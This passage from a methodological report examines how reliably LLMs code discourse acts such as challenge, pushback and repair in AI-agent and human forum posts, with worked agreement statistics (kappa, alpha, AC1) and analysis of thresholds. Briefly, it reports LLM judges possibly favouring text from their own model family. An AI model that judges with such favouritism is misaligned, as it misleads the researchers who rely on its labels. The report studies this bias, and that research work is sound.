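Choosing the best of several prompts also inflates the score. Baumann and colleagues had two people label 100 messages. The two agreed closely on pushback, with a kappa of 0.83 on the 90 messages they coded independently, and then resolved their disagreements. For each labelling task, the researchers tested 9 to 11 models on the 100 messages, with two to four wordings of the prompt, and reported each model's best result. For pushback, some models were too expensive to run and others returned invalid labels. GPT-5.4 judged correctly whether a message was pushback 83% of the time, and Qwen-3.5-9B, the cheaper model they used for the full run, did so 79% of the time.

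If ten prompts were each right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the best of them would score about 82% on 100 messages by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the inflation is smaller, and testing the chosen prompt on a fresh sample would remove it. Even at 79% accuracy, the reported 46% pushback rate could be far off unless the false positives and missed cases happened to balance.

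The researcher should finalize the prompt, model version and settings before the full run. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that minor changes to a prompt can substantially alter the labels, and it recommends logging every request, setting and output. Mixing agents' and people's messages in the same batches also helps keep an unnoticed change in the model from affecting only one group's labels.

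### Which acts models code well

Ahtisham and colleagues provide the most detailed results for individual acts. They had Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 sort the tutors' messages in 30 maths lessons into 11 moves. The table compares their results with those from other studies. The rows are only roughly comparable because kappa depends partly on how common each act is and how many labels there are.

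| What the model coded | Agreement with people | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Praise; emotional support | Kappa above 0.60 | Ahtisham and colleagues |
| Error correction; explanation | Kappa 0.30–0.50 | Ahtisham and colleagues |
| Prompting a student; restating an idea; probing a student's thinking | Kappa often below 0.20 | Ahtisham and colleagues |
| Whether a user pushes back | 79% correct | Baumann and colleagues |
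| Which kind of pushback, if any | 67% correct | Baumann and colleagues |
| Whether a reply supports or opposes a post's judgment | Kappa 0.64 with one annotator, 0.35 with another | Hua and colleagues |
| Whether a reply is relevant to the post | Kappa 0.35 and 0.40 | Hua and colleagues |

Models do best when the wording reveals the act. "Great job!" is nearly always praise. Corrections often contain an explicit "no" and a replacement, which helps, but the line between correction and explanation is less clear. Models do worst on acts that depend on what the speaker is trying to do. A tutor may ask the same "What next?" to prompt the student, break the task into steps or test the student's reasoning.

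This suggests that models should code explicit corrections better than challenges phrased as questions, because "Source?" is hard to code for the same reason as "What next?" None of these studies has a separate code for concession. Accuracy on praise is not evidence of accuracy on concession, because a model that relies on phrases such as "good point" will also count polite remarks as concessions.

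A better model can't fix every disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that 38% of their classifier's errors were on ambiguous sessions, where human coders had also disagreed. Another 27% involved phrases whose meaning depended on context, such as "I don't understand", and 22% involved students whose aims changed during the session. The rest were unusual cases.

Hua and colleagues' two human annotators agreed almost perfectly about which replies were relevant (kappa 0.92), and both disagreed with the model's labels in the same direction. This suggests that the category was clear enough but the model applied it wrongly. Researchers can fix that kind of error by adding a rule to the prompt and testing it on new replies.

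### Having models check labels

Ahtisham and colleagues also asked each model to review its own labels against the codebook and keep or change them. This raised average kappa from 0.32 to 0.64. Having a different model do the review raised it to only 0.44, and some pairings made the labels worse. The improvement from self-checking was largest for the acts that depend on intent. (The averages are rough. The paper also gives 0.77 for Gemini, 0.73 for GPT-5 and more than 0.60 for Claude after self-checking, which would make the overall average at least 0.70.)

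The labels they used as the standard also came partly from Gemini. One researcher and Gemini each coded all 1,881 messages. They disagreed on 501, and for each of these a second person picked one of the two labels without knowing which was Gemini's. This person picked Gemini's label 53% of the time, so Gemini's original labels matched the final standard on about 88% of all messages. Yet in the main experiment, the same model with the same codebook had low agreement with that standard (0.32) until it checked its work. Differences in the prompts, differences in the text the model saw, or variation between runs could explain this. The 0.32 may therefore understate what a single pass can achieve, and the gain from checking may be smaller elsewhere.

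Agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are right. In *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework*, Do, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had people and two OpenAI models rate how actively members of three-person groups took part in solving a puzzle. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The models scored 0.85 to 0.89 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.66 with the human consensus. The two human coders scored 0.97 with each other.

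A more detailed codebook helped the human coders more than the models. The human coders' agreement with each other rose from 0.91 in the first stage to nearly 1.00 in the last, while the models' overall agreement with them rose by at most 0.04 and sometimes fell. The human coders had also met regularly to discuss their disagreements, so they had probably learned distinctions that weren't in the codebook.

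Kim and Mitchell tried a similar discussion between models. Two GPT-4o mini coders labelled excerpts from lessons, court cases, interviews and medical abstracts. When they disagreed, they debated the case for up to three rounds. If they then agreed, they wrote a new rule for similar cases, and afterwards they recoded everything using what they had learned.

Agreement between the two coders was above 0.85 for every label, but their accuracy varied much more. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Since both coders were the same model, they could easily make the same mistakes. Measured reliability for challenge would be high even if both coders missed every objection phrased as a question.

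Longer debates with fewer resolved disagreements tended to precede more accurate recoding. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing over borderline cases clarifies the codes. But they did not vary how much the coders argued, so this correlation gives little reason to instruct models to concede less. Disagreement is more useful for finding cases that need human review. Average accuracy was only 0.60 where the coders' labels conflicted or either coder answered "undecidable".

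The debates themselves contain many of the acts studied in this field. In one, the coders repeatedly disputed whether "what about negative harmony" was a real question or a rhetorical one. They often wrote that they understood or appreciated the other's view before restating their own, which would count as a concession under a loose codebook. Kim and Mitchell report that the models asked far fewer questions than human discussants and didn't draw on personal experience. But they took the human side of the comparison from earlier literature and did not have people discuss the same excerpts, so the contrast only suggests how human coders would have handled these disagreements. The prompts also encouraged constructive discussion, which may explain some of the courtesy.

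### Variation between runs

A model can give the same message different labels on different runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models code German survey answers twice at temperature zero. Only one produced identical labels both times, though the other two were highly consistent.

A model's accuracy can stay the same across repeated runs even when its individual labels change, because a newly correct label can offset a newly wrong one. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) reports that accuracy hardly varied across five runs at temperature zero. That is reassuring for studies that report only totals, but studies that follow particular exchanges, such as whether an agent answered a given challenge, also need the individual labels to be stable.

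Repeated runs can also help researchers find doubtful cases, but only with some models. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) classified each passage from police incident logs five times at a temperature of 0.7, on the reasoning that only uncertain labels would change. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested this idea by running several models ten times on texts that people had also coded. With GPT-OSS-20B, the label changed at least once for 41% of the texts on which the human coders disagreed and 11% of those on which they agreed. Mistral-7B and the Gemma 3 models showed no clear difference between the two groups.

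Asking the model how confident it is has the same limitation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* shows one run in which stated confidence matched accuracy well and another in which the model was overconfident, so its confidence did not help find errors.

Taking the most common label from several runs removes some random errors, but it can't correct consistent ones. If a model always labels "Source?" as a neutral request, even when it is a challenge, every run will give the same wrong label, and the agreement between runs will make that label look reliable.

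### Cues the model should ignore

Hua and colleagues told the model to ignore PTT's push and boo tags but left them visible. If the model used the tags anyway, it had information about the human replies that it lacked for those on Moltbook, which could explain part of the difference between the sites.

Hua and colleagues tested this by removing every tag from the PTT replies and coding all 278 threads again. They left the Moltbook threads unchanged, so any differences there came from variation between runs.

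| Agreement between the first and second runs (kappa) | PTT, tags removed | Moltbook, unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| All five labels | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Align or challenge | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Relevant or off-topic | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The tags evidently had little effect on the choice between align and challenge. PTT's challenge rate rose slightly without them, from 26.2% to 28.9%, so the tags had not created the gap between the sites. In the Moltbook column, about 9% of replies changed label even though the input was the same. In one thread, the model first labeled 14 replies as agreeing and one as neutral, then 10 and five. The number of challenges in that thread, which mattered most, was zero both times.

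The 0.86 is an imperfect ceiling because it comes from Moltbook rather than PTT. PTT's jokes and slang may cause more variation between runs than agents' comments do. If so, the tags had even less effect than the table suggests. Running the original PTT threads twice with their tags would have given a direct baseline.

The second run also let us check the labels against users' tags, which the model had not seen. The model coded 52.0% of booed replies as challenges, compared with 21.1% of those with a push tag. The tags are an imperfect standard, since people can boo the person a post criticises, but the labels clearly captured some of the disagreement that users had marked.

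Names and other labels can also influence models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) compares models' scores for identical texts under different author labels. In one case, Claude scored a text 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model, and in another, Gemini scored a text 0.28 points lower. These were quality ratings, not codes for discourse acts, but they are a good reason to remove usernames, site names and vote counts before coding. To test whether a site name matters, a researcher could code a few hundred comments twice, swapping "Reddit" and "Moltbook" the second time.

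### Annotators and agents from the same model family

Removing names doesn't hide an agent's writing style. Hua and colleagues used Claude models to code both sites, and an unknown share of Moltbook's agents also run on Claude, so the annotator and the agents could have the same blind spots. For example, if Claude often expresses disagreement as a polite question, a Claude annotator might recognise that disagreement especially well, or might mistake it for ordinary politeness.

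Hua and colleagues could not test this by comparing Claude agents with others, because Moltbook's data rarely shows which model an agent uses. The field for an agent's software framework was empty for all 171,700 accounts in their snapshot. Of the 230 accounts in their coded threads that had a profile description, only eight named a model.

Research on quality ratings suggests that models can favour machine-written text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers preferred research papers written by LLMs, and linked this to features such as a more varied vocabulary. When a model polished part of some human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Polishing may have improved the papers, so the increase isn't necessarily due to bias. We also can't infer from a model's preference for a style whether it would find more or fewer challenges in text written that way.

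Chen and colleagues examined a different family effect. They conclude that agents revising a prompt reached their best results faster when the model using the prompt came from their own family. Codex and Gemini's agent did, but Claude Code needed seven versions to reach its best score with a Claude model and only five with GPT-5.2. The evidence for this advantage is mixed, and it has little bearing on how a model reads messages from its own family.

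The human check on Hua and colleagues' reply codes comes closest to testing whether a model codes acts differently in agents' and people's messages. Two annotators confirmed 70% and 73% of the model's challenge labels on Moltbook but 25% and 42% on PTT. The model's challenge labels therefore seem more reliable for agents' messages than for people's. Shared model family may not explain the difference, since the PTT replies were in Mandarin and full of jokes. The PTT figures also come from just 12 replies in six threads.

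Coding the same messages with models from different companies is a partial test for family bias, and Zhang and colleagues used annotators from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the gap between agents and people changes greatly with the annotator, the choice of model is affecting the result. If it doesn't change, the models may still share an error, as the high agreement between Do and colleagues' models shows. Ruling out a shared error requires human coders to code messages from both groups without being told which came from agents.

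## Agreement between coders

Researchers usually check an automatic coder against human coders, but people also disagree about what counts as a challenge or a repair. Researchers therefore have two or more people label the same messages independently and measure how often they agree. High agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that different coders apply the codebook in the same way, but not evidence that the labels are right. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that coders can also agree because the guidelines are oversimplified or biased.

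### Five measures of agreement

For a yes-or-no code, two coders' labels fit into four cells. The letters stand for numbers of messages, and n is their total.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | a | b |
| First coder: no | c | d |

Raw agreement is the share of messages to which both coders gave the same label:

raw agreement = (a + d) / n

Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance. It compares the coders with two imaginary ones who say yes just as often but pick their messages at random. If the first coder says yes to a share p₁ of the messages and the second to a share p₂, then:

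chance agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and uses one pooled rate, p, which is the average of p₁ and p₂:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), where expected disagreement is about 2p(1 − p)

The exact formula includes a small correction that hardly matters in large samples. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and rating scales.

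Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.5. Alpha uses the same quantity for expected disagreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn that the two coefficients use different models of chance, so they do not estimate the same thing.

Finally, agreement on positives leaves out the messages that both coders left unmarked:

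agreement on positives = 2a / (2a + b + c)

This is the F1 score that one coder would get if the other's labels were the standard.

### Two models code repair

Zhang and colleagues published the four counts for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged whether each challenge had led to a substantive repair.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 15 | 106 |
| Only GPT-5.4 yes | 9 | 131 |
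| Only Claude yes | 0 | 5 |
| Both no | 980 | 258 |
| Total | 1,004 | 500 |

On Moltbook, the models gave the same code to 995 of 1,004 episodes (99.1%). GPT-5.4 coded 2.39% of episodes as yes and Claude coded 1.49% as yes, so chance agreement is 0.0239 × 0.0149 + 0.9761 × 0.9851 = 0.962. Kappa is (0.991 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.962), or 0.76 with unrounded inputs. On Reddit, the models agreed on 72.8% of episodes. Chance agreement is 0.474 × 0.222 + 0.526 × 0.778 = 0.514, and kappa is 0.44.

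| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.1% | 72.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Agreement on positives | 77% | 61% |

Kappa and alpha are only approximately equivalent for two coders with no missing labels, although James describes them as equivalent. They differ in the Reddit column, where GPT-5.4 used the yes label more than twice as often as Claude. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of yes labels, while alpha counts the difference between those rates as further disagreement.

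The four counts also show the direction of the disagreements, which none of the coefficients captures. In 131 of the 136 disagreements on Reddit, GPT-5.4 coded yes and Claude coded no. Given how often each model coded yes, the highest raw agreement they could have reached was 74.8%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.48. Their actual agreement was close to that, so nearly all of their disagreement was about how much it takes to count as a repair. Random disagreements would have been split more evenly between the two directions. Researchers can fix a difference in strictness by clarifying the codebook, but they need a more careful coder to reduce random errors.

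### What rarity does to the coefficients

In 980 of the 995 agreements on Moltbook, both models coded the episode as having no repair. A coder who always answered no would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 97.6% of the episodes, with a kappa of zero.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of a system that collects reports of AI harms, and most of the output was correct. Kappa was 0.000 where one annotator gave the same answer throughout. That zero is informative, because an annotator who never uses a label has not shown that they can recognise the cases it applies to. The paper treats the zero as a flaw in kappa and relies on raw agreement and AC1 instead.

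*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets a similar pattern in the opposite way. Three models had high raw agreement because they agreed that almost no answers belonged to one category, but their kappas were low because they disagreed about which few answers did.

AC1 usually stays high even when an act is rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in 11.8% of cases. Kappa for that question was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one answer makes up more than 60% of cases, which would include nearly every study of challenge, concession or correction.

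That advice is risky for these acts. Menzner and Leidner note that AC1 can be positive even when coders label at random. Suppose two coders each mark a random 2% of messages as concessions. They agree on 96% of messages, and AC1 is also 0.96, but kappa is zero and agreement on positives is 2%. Two coders can therefore get a high AC1 for a rare act even if neither can recognise it.

Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main coefficient before seeing the results, and to report raw agreement and the prevalence of each label with it. They don't recommend one coefficient for every study. For rare acts, they also suggest looking at agreement on positives and on negatives separately. Publishing the four counts is better still, since a reader can then calculate any of these.

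### How few cases a high kappa can rest on

Kappa avoids the worst problem with raw agreement, but for a rare act it depends on very few messages. On Moltbook, both models coded the same 15 messages as repairs. If Claude had coded five of those as non-repairs, kappa would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.58, while raw agreement would have fallen only from 99.1% to 98.6% and AC1 would still have been 0.99. Five such changes on Reddit would have lowered kappa from 0.44 to 0.42.

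James recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient. A standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the Moltbook kappa. The interval is wide despite the sample of 1,004 episodes because only 24 of them contained a repair according to either model.

Many of the other episodes required no judgment, because nobody posted after the challenge and the only possible answer was no. On the 100 Moltbook challenges from Zhang and colleagues' shorter cue list, the two models agreed 99 times, with a kappa of 0.88, but only nine of those challenges had any later comment. On those nine, the models agreed eight times, with a kappa of 0.78. Including the 91 challenges without later comments therefore raised both raw agreement and kappa without testing the models' judgment.

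Challenges that got no reply could affect agreement even more on Reddit, where they made up about 41% of challenges in the study's main data. If the share was the same in the sample that the models coded, about 206 of the 258 episodes that both models coded "no" were automatic, because there was no reply to code. On the other 294 episodes, the models would have agreed only 54% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.2. These figures are estimates, since the sample came from an earlier period, but a study of repair should report agreement for the challenges that received a reply as well as for all of them.

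### The human check on Reddit and Moltbook

One trained annotator coded 55 of those 100 Moltbook episodes for repair without seeing the models' codes. The annotator found four repairs, GPT-5.4 found three and Claude found two. Kappa with the annotator was 0.85 for GPT-5.4 and 0.65 for Claude, which Zhang and colleagues call "near-perfect" and "substantial" respectively.

Those two descriptions differ by only one episode. Only five of the 55 episodes had any comments after the challenge, so only those five required a real decision. GPT-5.4 matched the annotator on four of them and Claude on three.

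GPT-5.4's one disagreement with the annotator came from an unclear rule. A third agent joined after the challenge, and the challenged author never returned. The definition allowed a repair by any participant, so the annotator counted the third agent's contribution as one. Both models coded no repair, apparently because the author had not responded.

A second annotator labelled a separate set of 55 episodes, with ten in common so that the researchers could compare the two annotators. The second annotator misread the task and judged whether the challenge was substantive, not whether a repair followed it. Kappa with the first annotator and with both models was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues were right to exclude the labels, since they were for a different question, but they then had no measure of whether two people agree about what a repair is. They could have retrained the annotator or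 found another.

The check also covers only Moltbook, where the models' repair rates were similarly low. No person coded the Reddit sample, so the check can't show which model's repair rate was more accurate there.

Zhang and colleagues tested their cue lists on the larger sample of 265 items, which included Reddit data and had more than one annotator. The annotators agreed on 95% of labels, and a third person settled the rest. This agreement is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a chance-corrected figure.

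### The human check on PTT and Moltbook

Hua and colleagues had two people code 80 replies, 40 from each site. They used the model's labels to balance the sample, taking from each site ten replies the model had coded as aligning, ten it had coded as challenges, ten it had removed as off-topic and ten it had kept. A random sample would have been nearly useless, because 20 relevant replies from Moltbook would have included about two challenges, and 20 replies from PTT about one that was off-topic.

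| Kappa | Model and first annotator | Model and second annotator | The two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic or relevant | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Align or challenge | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Align or challenge, PTT only | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Align or challenge, Moltbook only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The two annotators disagreed with each other about the relevance of only one of the 40 replies. Both disagreed with the model on five of the 20 Moltbook replies, and on the 20 PTT replies one disagreed with it on eight and the other on seven. The paper's own figures therefore suggest that it is wrong to describe nearly all of the model's mistakes on this code as Moltbook replies the model should have kept.

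Distinguishing align from challenge was harder. The agreement score of 0.55 is based on 27 replies, of which the annotators agreed on 21. It excludes the other 13 replies drawn for this test because at least one annotator gave them a different code, such as neutral addition. The score therefore does not measure disagreement about whether a reply took a side at all, which is often the hardest part of recognising a challenge.

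Because of the exclusions, the figures in one row also describe different sets of replies. On PTT, the first annotator's 0.64 covers 12 replies and the second's 0.00 covers 18. Part of the difference comes from how readily each annotator used the middle categories.

### Balanced samples and natural rates

As Hua and colleagues themselves point out, none of these kappas is comparable with one from a random sample. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that kappa tends to be higher when coders use all the categories about equally often. To show the size of this effect, the table compares the true labels with those of the automatic coder from the start of the report (80% recall, 95% specificity) at three prevalences.

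| True share of challenges | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced sample) | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 86% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 71% |
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.94 | 38% |

The coder recognises challenges equally well in every row. As challenges become rare, kappa falls by half because a growing share of the messages coded as challenges are false positives. AC1 rises because most messages are easy to code as non-challenges. The two coefficients are equal in the balanced sample and were nearly equal in Hua and colleagues' sample.

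If a researcher validated this coder on a balanced sample and correctly reported a kappa of 0.75, that figure would be misleading for a forum where 2% of messages are challenges. To estimate kappa for the forum, the researcher would have to weight each sampled message by how common its type is there.

Another drawback of balancing on the model's labels is that it reveals little about the challenges the model missed, although it shows how often people confirm those it found. For the align-or-challenge test, Hua and colleagues drew no replies that the model had coded as neutral additions, so any polite objections among those replies went unchecked.

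### Cut-offs

Researchers often describe kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide. There is no agreed minimum either, as *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* uses 0.60 but notes that many texts argue for 0.80.

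The label can also depend on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1 because the two coefficients are not comparable.

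Any fixed cut-off for kappa would also be stricter for rare acts, as the table of prevalences shows. It is more useful to consider how coding errors would affect the result. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to show that one forum has twenty times as many repairs as another, while 0.8 may be too low to establish a 10% difference.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Another approach is to compare a model's agreement with people to the agreement between people. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 21 aspects of supportive conversations, such as whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions. The median on the partial-credit version of kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model tended to agree less with the experts on aspects where the experts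 agreed less with each other (a correlation of 0.67).

The comparison slightly favours the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another individual expert but compared the model with the median of all three, which smooths out individual mistakes. Human agreement is still needed to interpret the model's kappa, since 0.5 is a poor result if trained people reach 0.9 and a good one if they reach 0.5.

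A model can agree with a human coder more than two human coders agree with each other. When Hua and colleagues tested whether posts were gossip, kappa was 0.53 between the two annotators, but 0.74 between the model and one annotator and 0.44 between the model and the other. This can happen because human coders make mistakes. If two people each label 85% of messages correctly on a yes-or-no code and their errors are unrelated, they agree with each other on 74.5% of messages, while a model that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on 85%.

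Reaching the human level of agreement doesn't prove that a model is as good as a person, because it could get there by repeating people's mistakes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) avoids treating any person's labels as correct by adding the model to the group of annotators and calculating alpha for the mixed group. If alpha doesn't fall, the model is behaving like another annotator. This test is weak in a large group, though. With ten people and one model, only 10 of the 55 pairs of coders include the model, so even a poor model would not lower alpha much.

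### Texts that divide people and models

Some disagreement comes from the messages themselves. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students and 13 models used the same codebooks to code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Alpha among the students ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where their agreement was no better than chance.

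The models disagreed most about the texts that divided the students. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, two models picked at random would disagree about 7.5% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous, and 25% of the time where they were split. In the other seven studies, the figures were 8.5% and 23.9%. The paper concludes that a mismatch between a model and a person is not necessarily the model's error, because the text or codebook may be ambiguous.

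In an experiment with one of the codebooks, the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with people, although two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

A text can have a right answer even when coders disagree about it. The PTT user who called a company accused of fraud "a fine company" presumably knew whether that was sarcasm, even if coders can't tell. Some of the messages that divide both people and models will be hard rather than ambiguous, and someone who knows the forum well might code them correctly. The 14 studies used political texts, so we don't yet know whether the same pattern holds for posts by AI agents.

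People who review the messages on which models disagree should also read some on which the models agree, because errors that the models share appear only there. For messages that remain doubtful, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes calculating the result twice, first counting all of them as no and then as yes. If every disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude counts as doubtful, the repair rate is between 21% and 48% on Reddit and between 1.5% and 2.4% on Moltbook. Even the lowest Reddit rate is far above the highest Moltbook rate, but the Reddit rate is very uncertain.

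### Why good pooled agreement is not enough

Studies often report one coefficient for all their data, which can hide a failure in one group. In Hua and colleagues' check, the model's kappa with the second annotator for align versus challenge was 0.35 overall, but 0.69 on Moltbook and 0.00 on PTT.

Pooled agreement can be excellent even when a study's result is false. Suppose people and agents each write 1,000 replies, and 100 in each group are challenges. A coder labels all the people's replies correctly but misses 50 of the agents' challenges, perhaps because they are politely worded. The coder's labels are correct for 97.5% of the 2,000 replies, and kappa is 0.84, or "almost perfect". The study would still report that agents challenge half as often as people.

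Calculating kappa separately for each group would expose the problem in this example, because kappa would be 1.00 for people and 0.64 for agents. Separate calculations would not always expose it, because kappa does not show whether a coder finds too many cases or too few. If the coder missed 25 of the agents' challenges and wrongly marked 33 of the people's ordinary replies as challenges, kappa would be 0.84 in both groups. The measured rates would be 7.5% for agents and 13.3% for people, although both groups challenged equally often.

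Calculating kappa separately for each group would also not reveal a bias that both coders share. A researcher therefore needs reliable labels for a sample from each group, and has to count each group's missed cases and false positives separately.

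## Conservative thresholds

A coder's threshold is the amount of evidence it needs to mark an act. A conservative threshold requires strong evidence, so the coder produces fewer false positives but misses more real cases. Whether this is the safe choice, as researchers often assume, depends on what they want to claim.

### Where the threshold sits

When a classifier gives each reply a score, such as a 70% probability of being a challenge, the researcher sets the threshold explicitly by choosing the lowest score that counts. With a cue list, the researcher sets it by choosing the cues. For example, a list with "that's wrong" is stricter than one with "wrong".

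The wording of a prompt can also change the threshold. Hua and colleagues ended their prompt for identifying gossip posts with "Be strict", and put the equivalent in the Mandarin version. The effect is unclear. The Mandarin prompt also included an instruction not to loosen or tighten the definition, so "strict" could have meant either following the definition closely or answering no in doubtful cases. By contrast, the *SWE-chat* prompt favoured marking pushback in doubtful messages that contained words such as "undo".

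Models given the same prompt can also have different thresholds. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models compare 600 answers to difficult exam questions with the correct answers and decide whether they matched. Average accuracy was 96.5%. On the items that nearly all combinations of model and prompt judged alike, three OpenAI models never accepted a wrong answer, while every error Gemini 3.7 Flash made was accepting one. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so some of this leniency may have been favouritism.

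More detailed prompts made the models stricter. Wrong answers accepted as correct made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with the longest prompt, while accuracy hardly changed. A model with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600 answers, so the longest prompt would lower the share of answers marked correct by about two percentage points. A shift of that size hardly matters for something that occurs in half of all messages, but it could leave an act that occurs in 2% of them undetected.

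When several coders label the same messages, the voting rule sets the threshold. Suppose three coders each have 70% recall and 95% specificity, and their errors are unrelated. If one vote is enough to mark a challenge, recall rises to 97% but specificity falls to 86%. If all three must agree, specificity is almost 100% but recall is only 34%. Requiring two votes gives 78% recall and 99% specificity, both better than a single coder, because two correct coders outvote one who is wrong.

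Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend majority votes or averages across two or three models. Voting helps less when one model is simply stricter than another. GPT-5.4 also coded almost all the Reddit repairs that Claude coded, so requiring both models to agree gives nearly the same repair rate as using Claude alone.

### What strictness does to a comparison

The formula from the start of the report gives the rate a coder will report:

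observed rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose 25% of people's replies and 10% of agents' replies are challenges, and a coder has the same error rates for both groups. A lenient coder with recall and specificity of 0.9 labels 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of people's replies as challenges and, by the same calculation, 18% of agents' replies. A strict coder has a recall of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99.

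| | Truth | Lenient coder | Strict coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 30% | 13.3% |
| Agents | 10% | 18% | 5.9% |
| Gap | 15 points | 12 points | 7.4 points |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The strict coder gets closer to the true ratio but halves the gap. Rearranging the formula shows why the gap shrinks:

observed gap = (recall + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is 0.8 for the lenient coder and 0.49 for the strict one. False positives distort the gap less, because subtracting one rate from the other removes most of them, but they remain in the ratio and pull it towards 1. A coder with no false positives would give the exact ratio, however many challenges it missed.

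A strict coder therefore works for the claim that people challenge 2.5 times as often as agents, and a lenient one works for the claim that people make 15 more challenges per 100 replies. Neither gives a good estimate of the agents' rate. A strict coder is also a poor choice for showing that something is absent, because it counts every case it misses as an absence. In this example, it would find no challenge in 94% of agents' replies, when the true figure is 90%. Hua and colleagues' measure of locked consensus has this weakness, since a thread counts as locked if the coder finds no challenge after the first agreement.

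If a coder does better than chance and its error rates are the same in both groups, it may understate the difference between them, in points or as a ratio, but it can't exaggerate the difference or create one where none exists. This guarantee no longer holds if the coder makes more errors on one group's text.

The two Moltbook studies use "conservative" in different senses. Zhang and colleagues call their repair cues conservative because most matches are real repairs, and they treat the resulting rates as lower bounds. Since the true rates may be higher, these figures are cautious evidence that people on Reddit make repairs, but not that agents don't.

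For Hua and colleagues, a conservative choice is one that can only weaken their own finding, which was that Moltbook had less gossip than PTT. When a post discussed another agent in the third person, they counted that agent as absent even if the post included its @-handle. Counting the agent as present would have excluded the post, so their choice could only add gossip on Moltbook. That made it conservative for their claim, even though it was the more lenient rule. This sense of the word is more useful because researchers have to say which claim they mean when they apply it.

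### Strict and lenient coding on Moltbook and Reddit

Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with a strict cue list. They removed ambiguous challenge cues such as "wrong", "stop" and "actually", along with the repair cues "i agree", "thanks for", "updated" and "corrected".

| | Reddit, full list | Reddit, strict list | Moltbook, full list | Moltbook, strict list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges found | 724,664 | 237,949 | 1,006 | 231 |
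| Challenged author returned | 40.9% | 44.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Direct repair found | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The number of challenges fell by 67% on Reddit and 77% on Moltbook, but the share of challenged authors who returned barely changed, so the gap in author return doesn't depend on the ambiguous cues. This stability is weak evidence that the cues identify real challenges, because replacing false challenges with real ones would change the return rate by only a few points. In a separate comparison within Reddit threads, authors returned beneath 43.5% of challenges and 37.4% of other replies at a similar depth.

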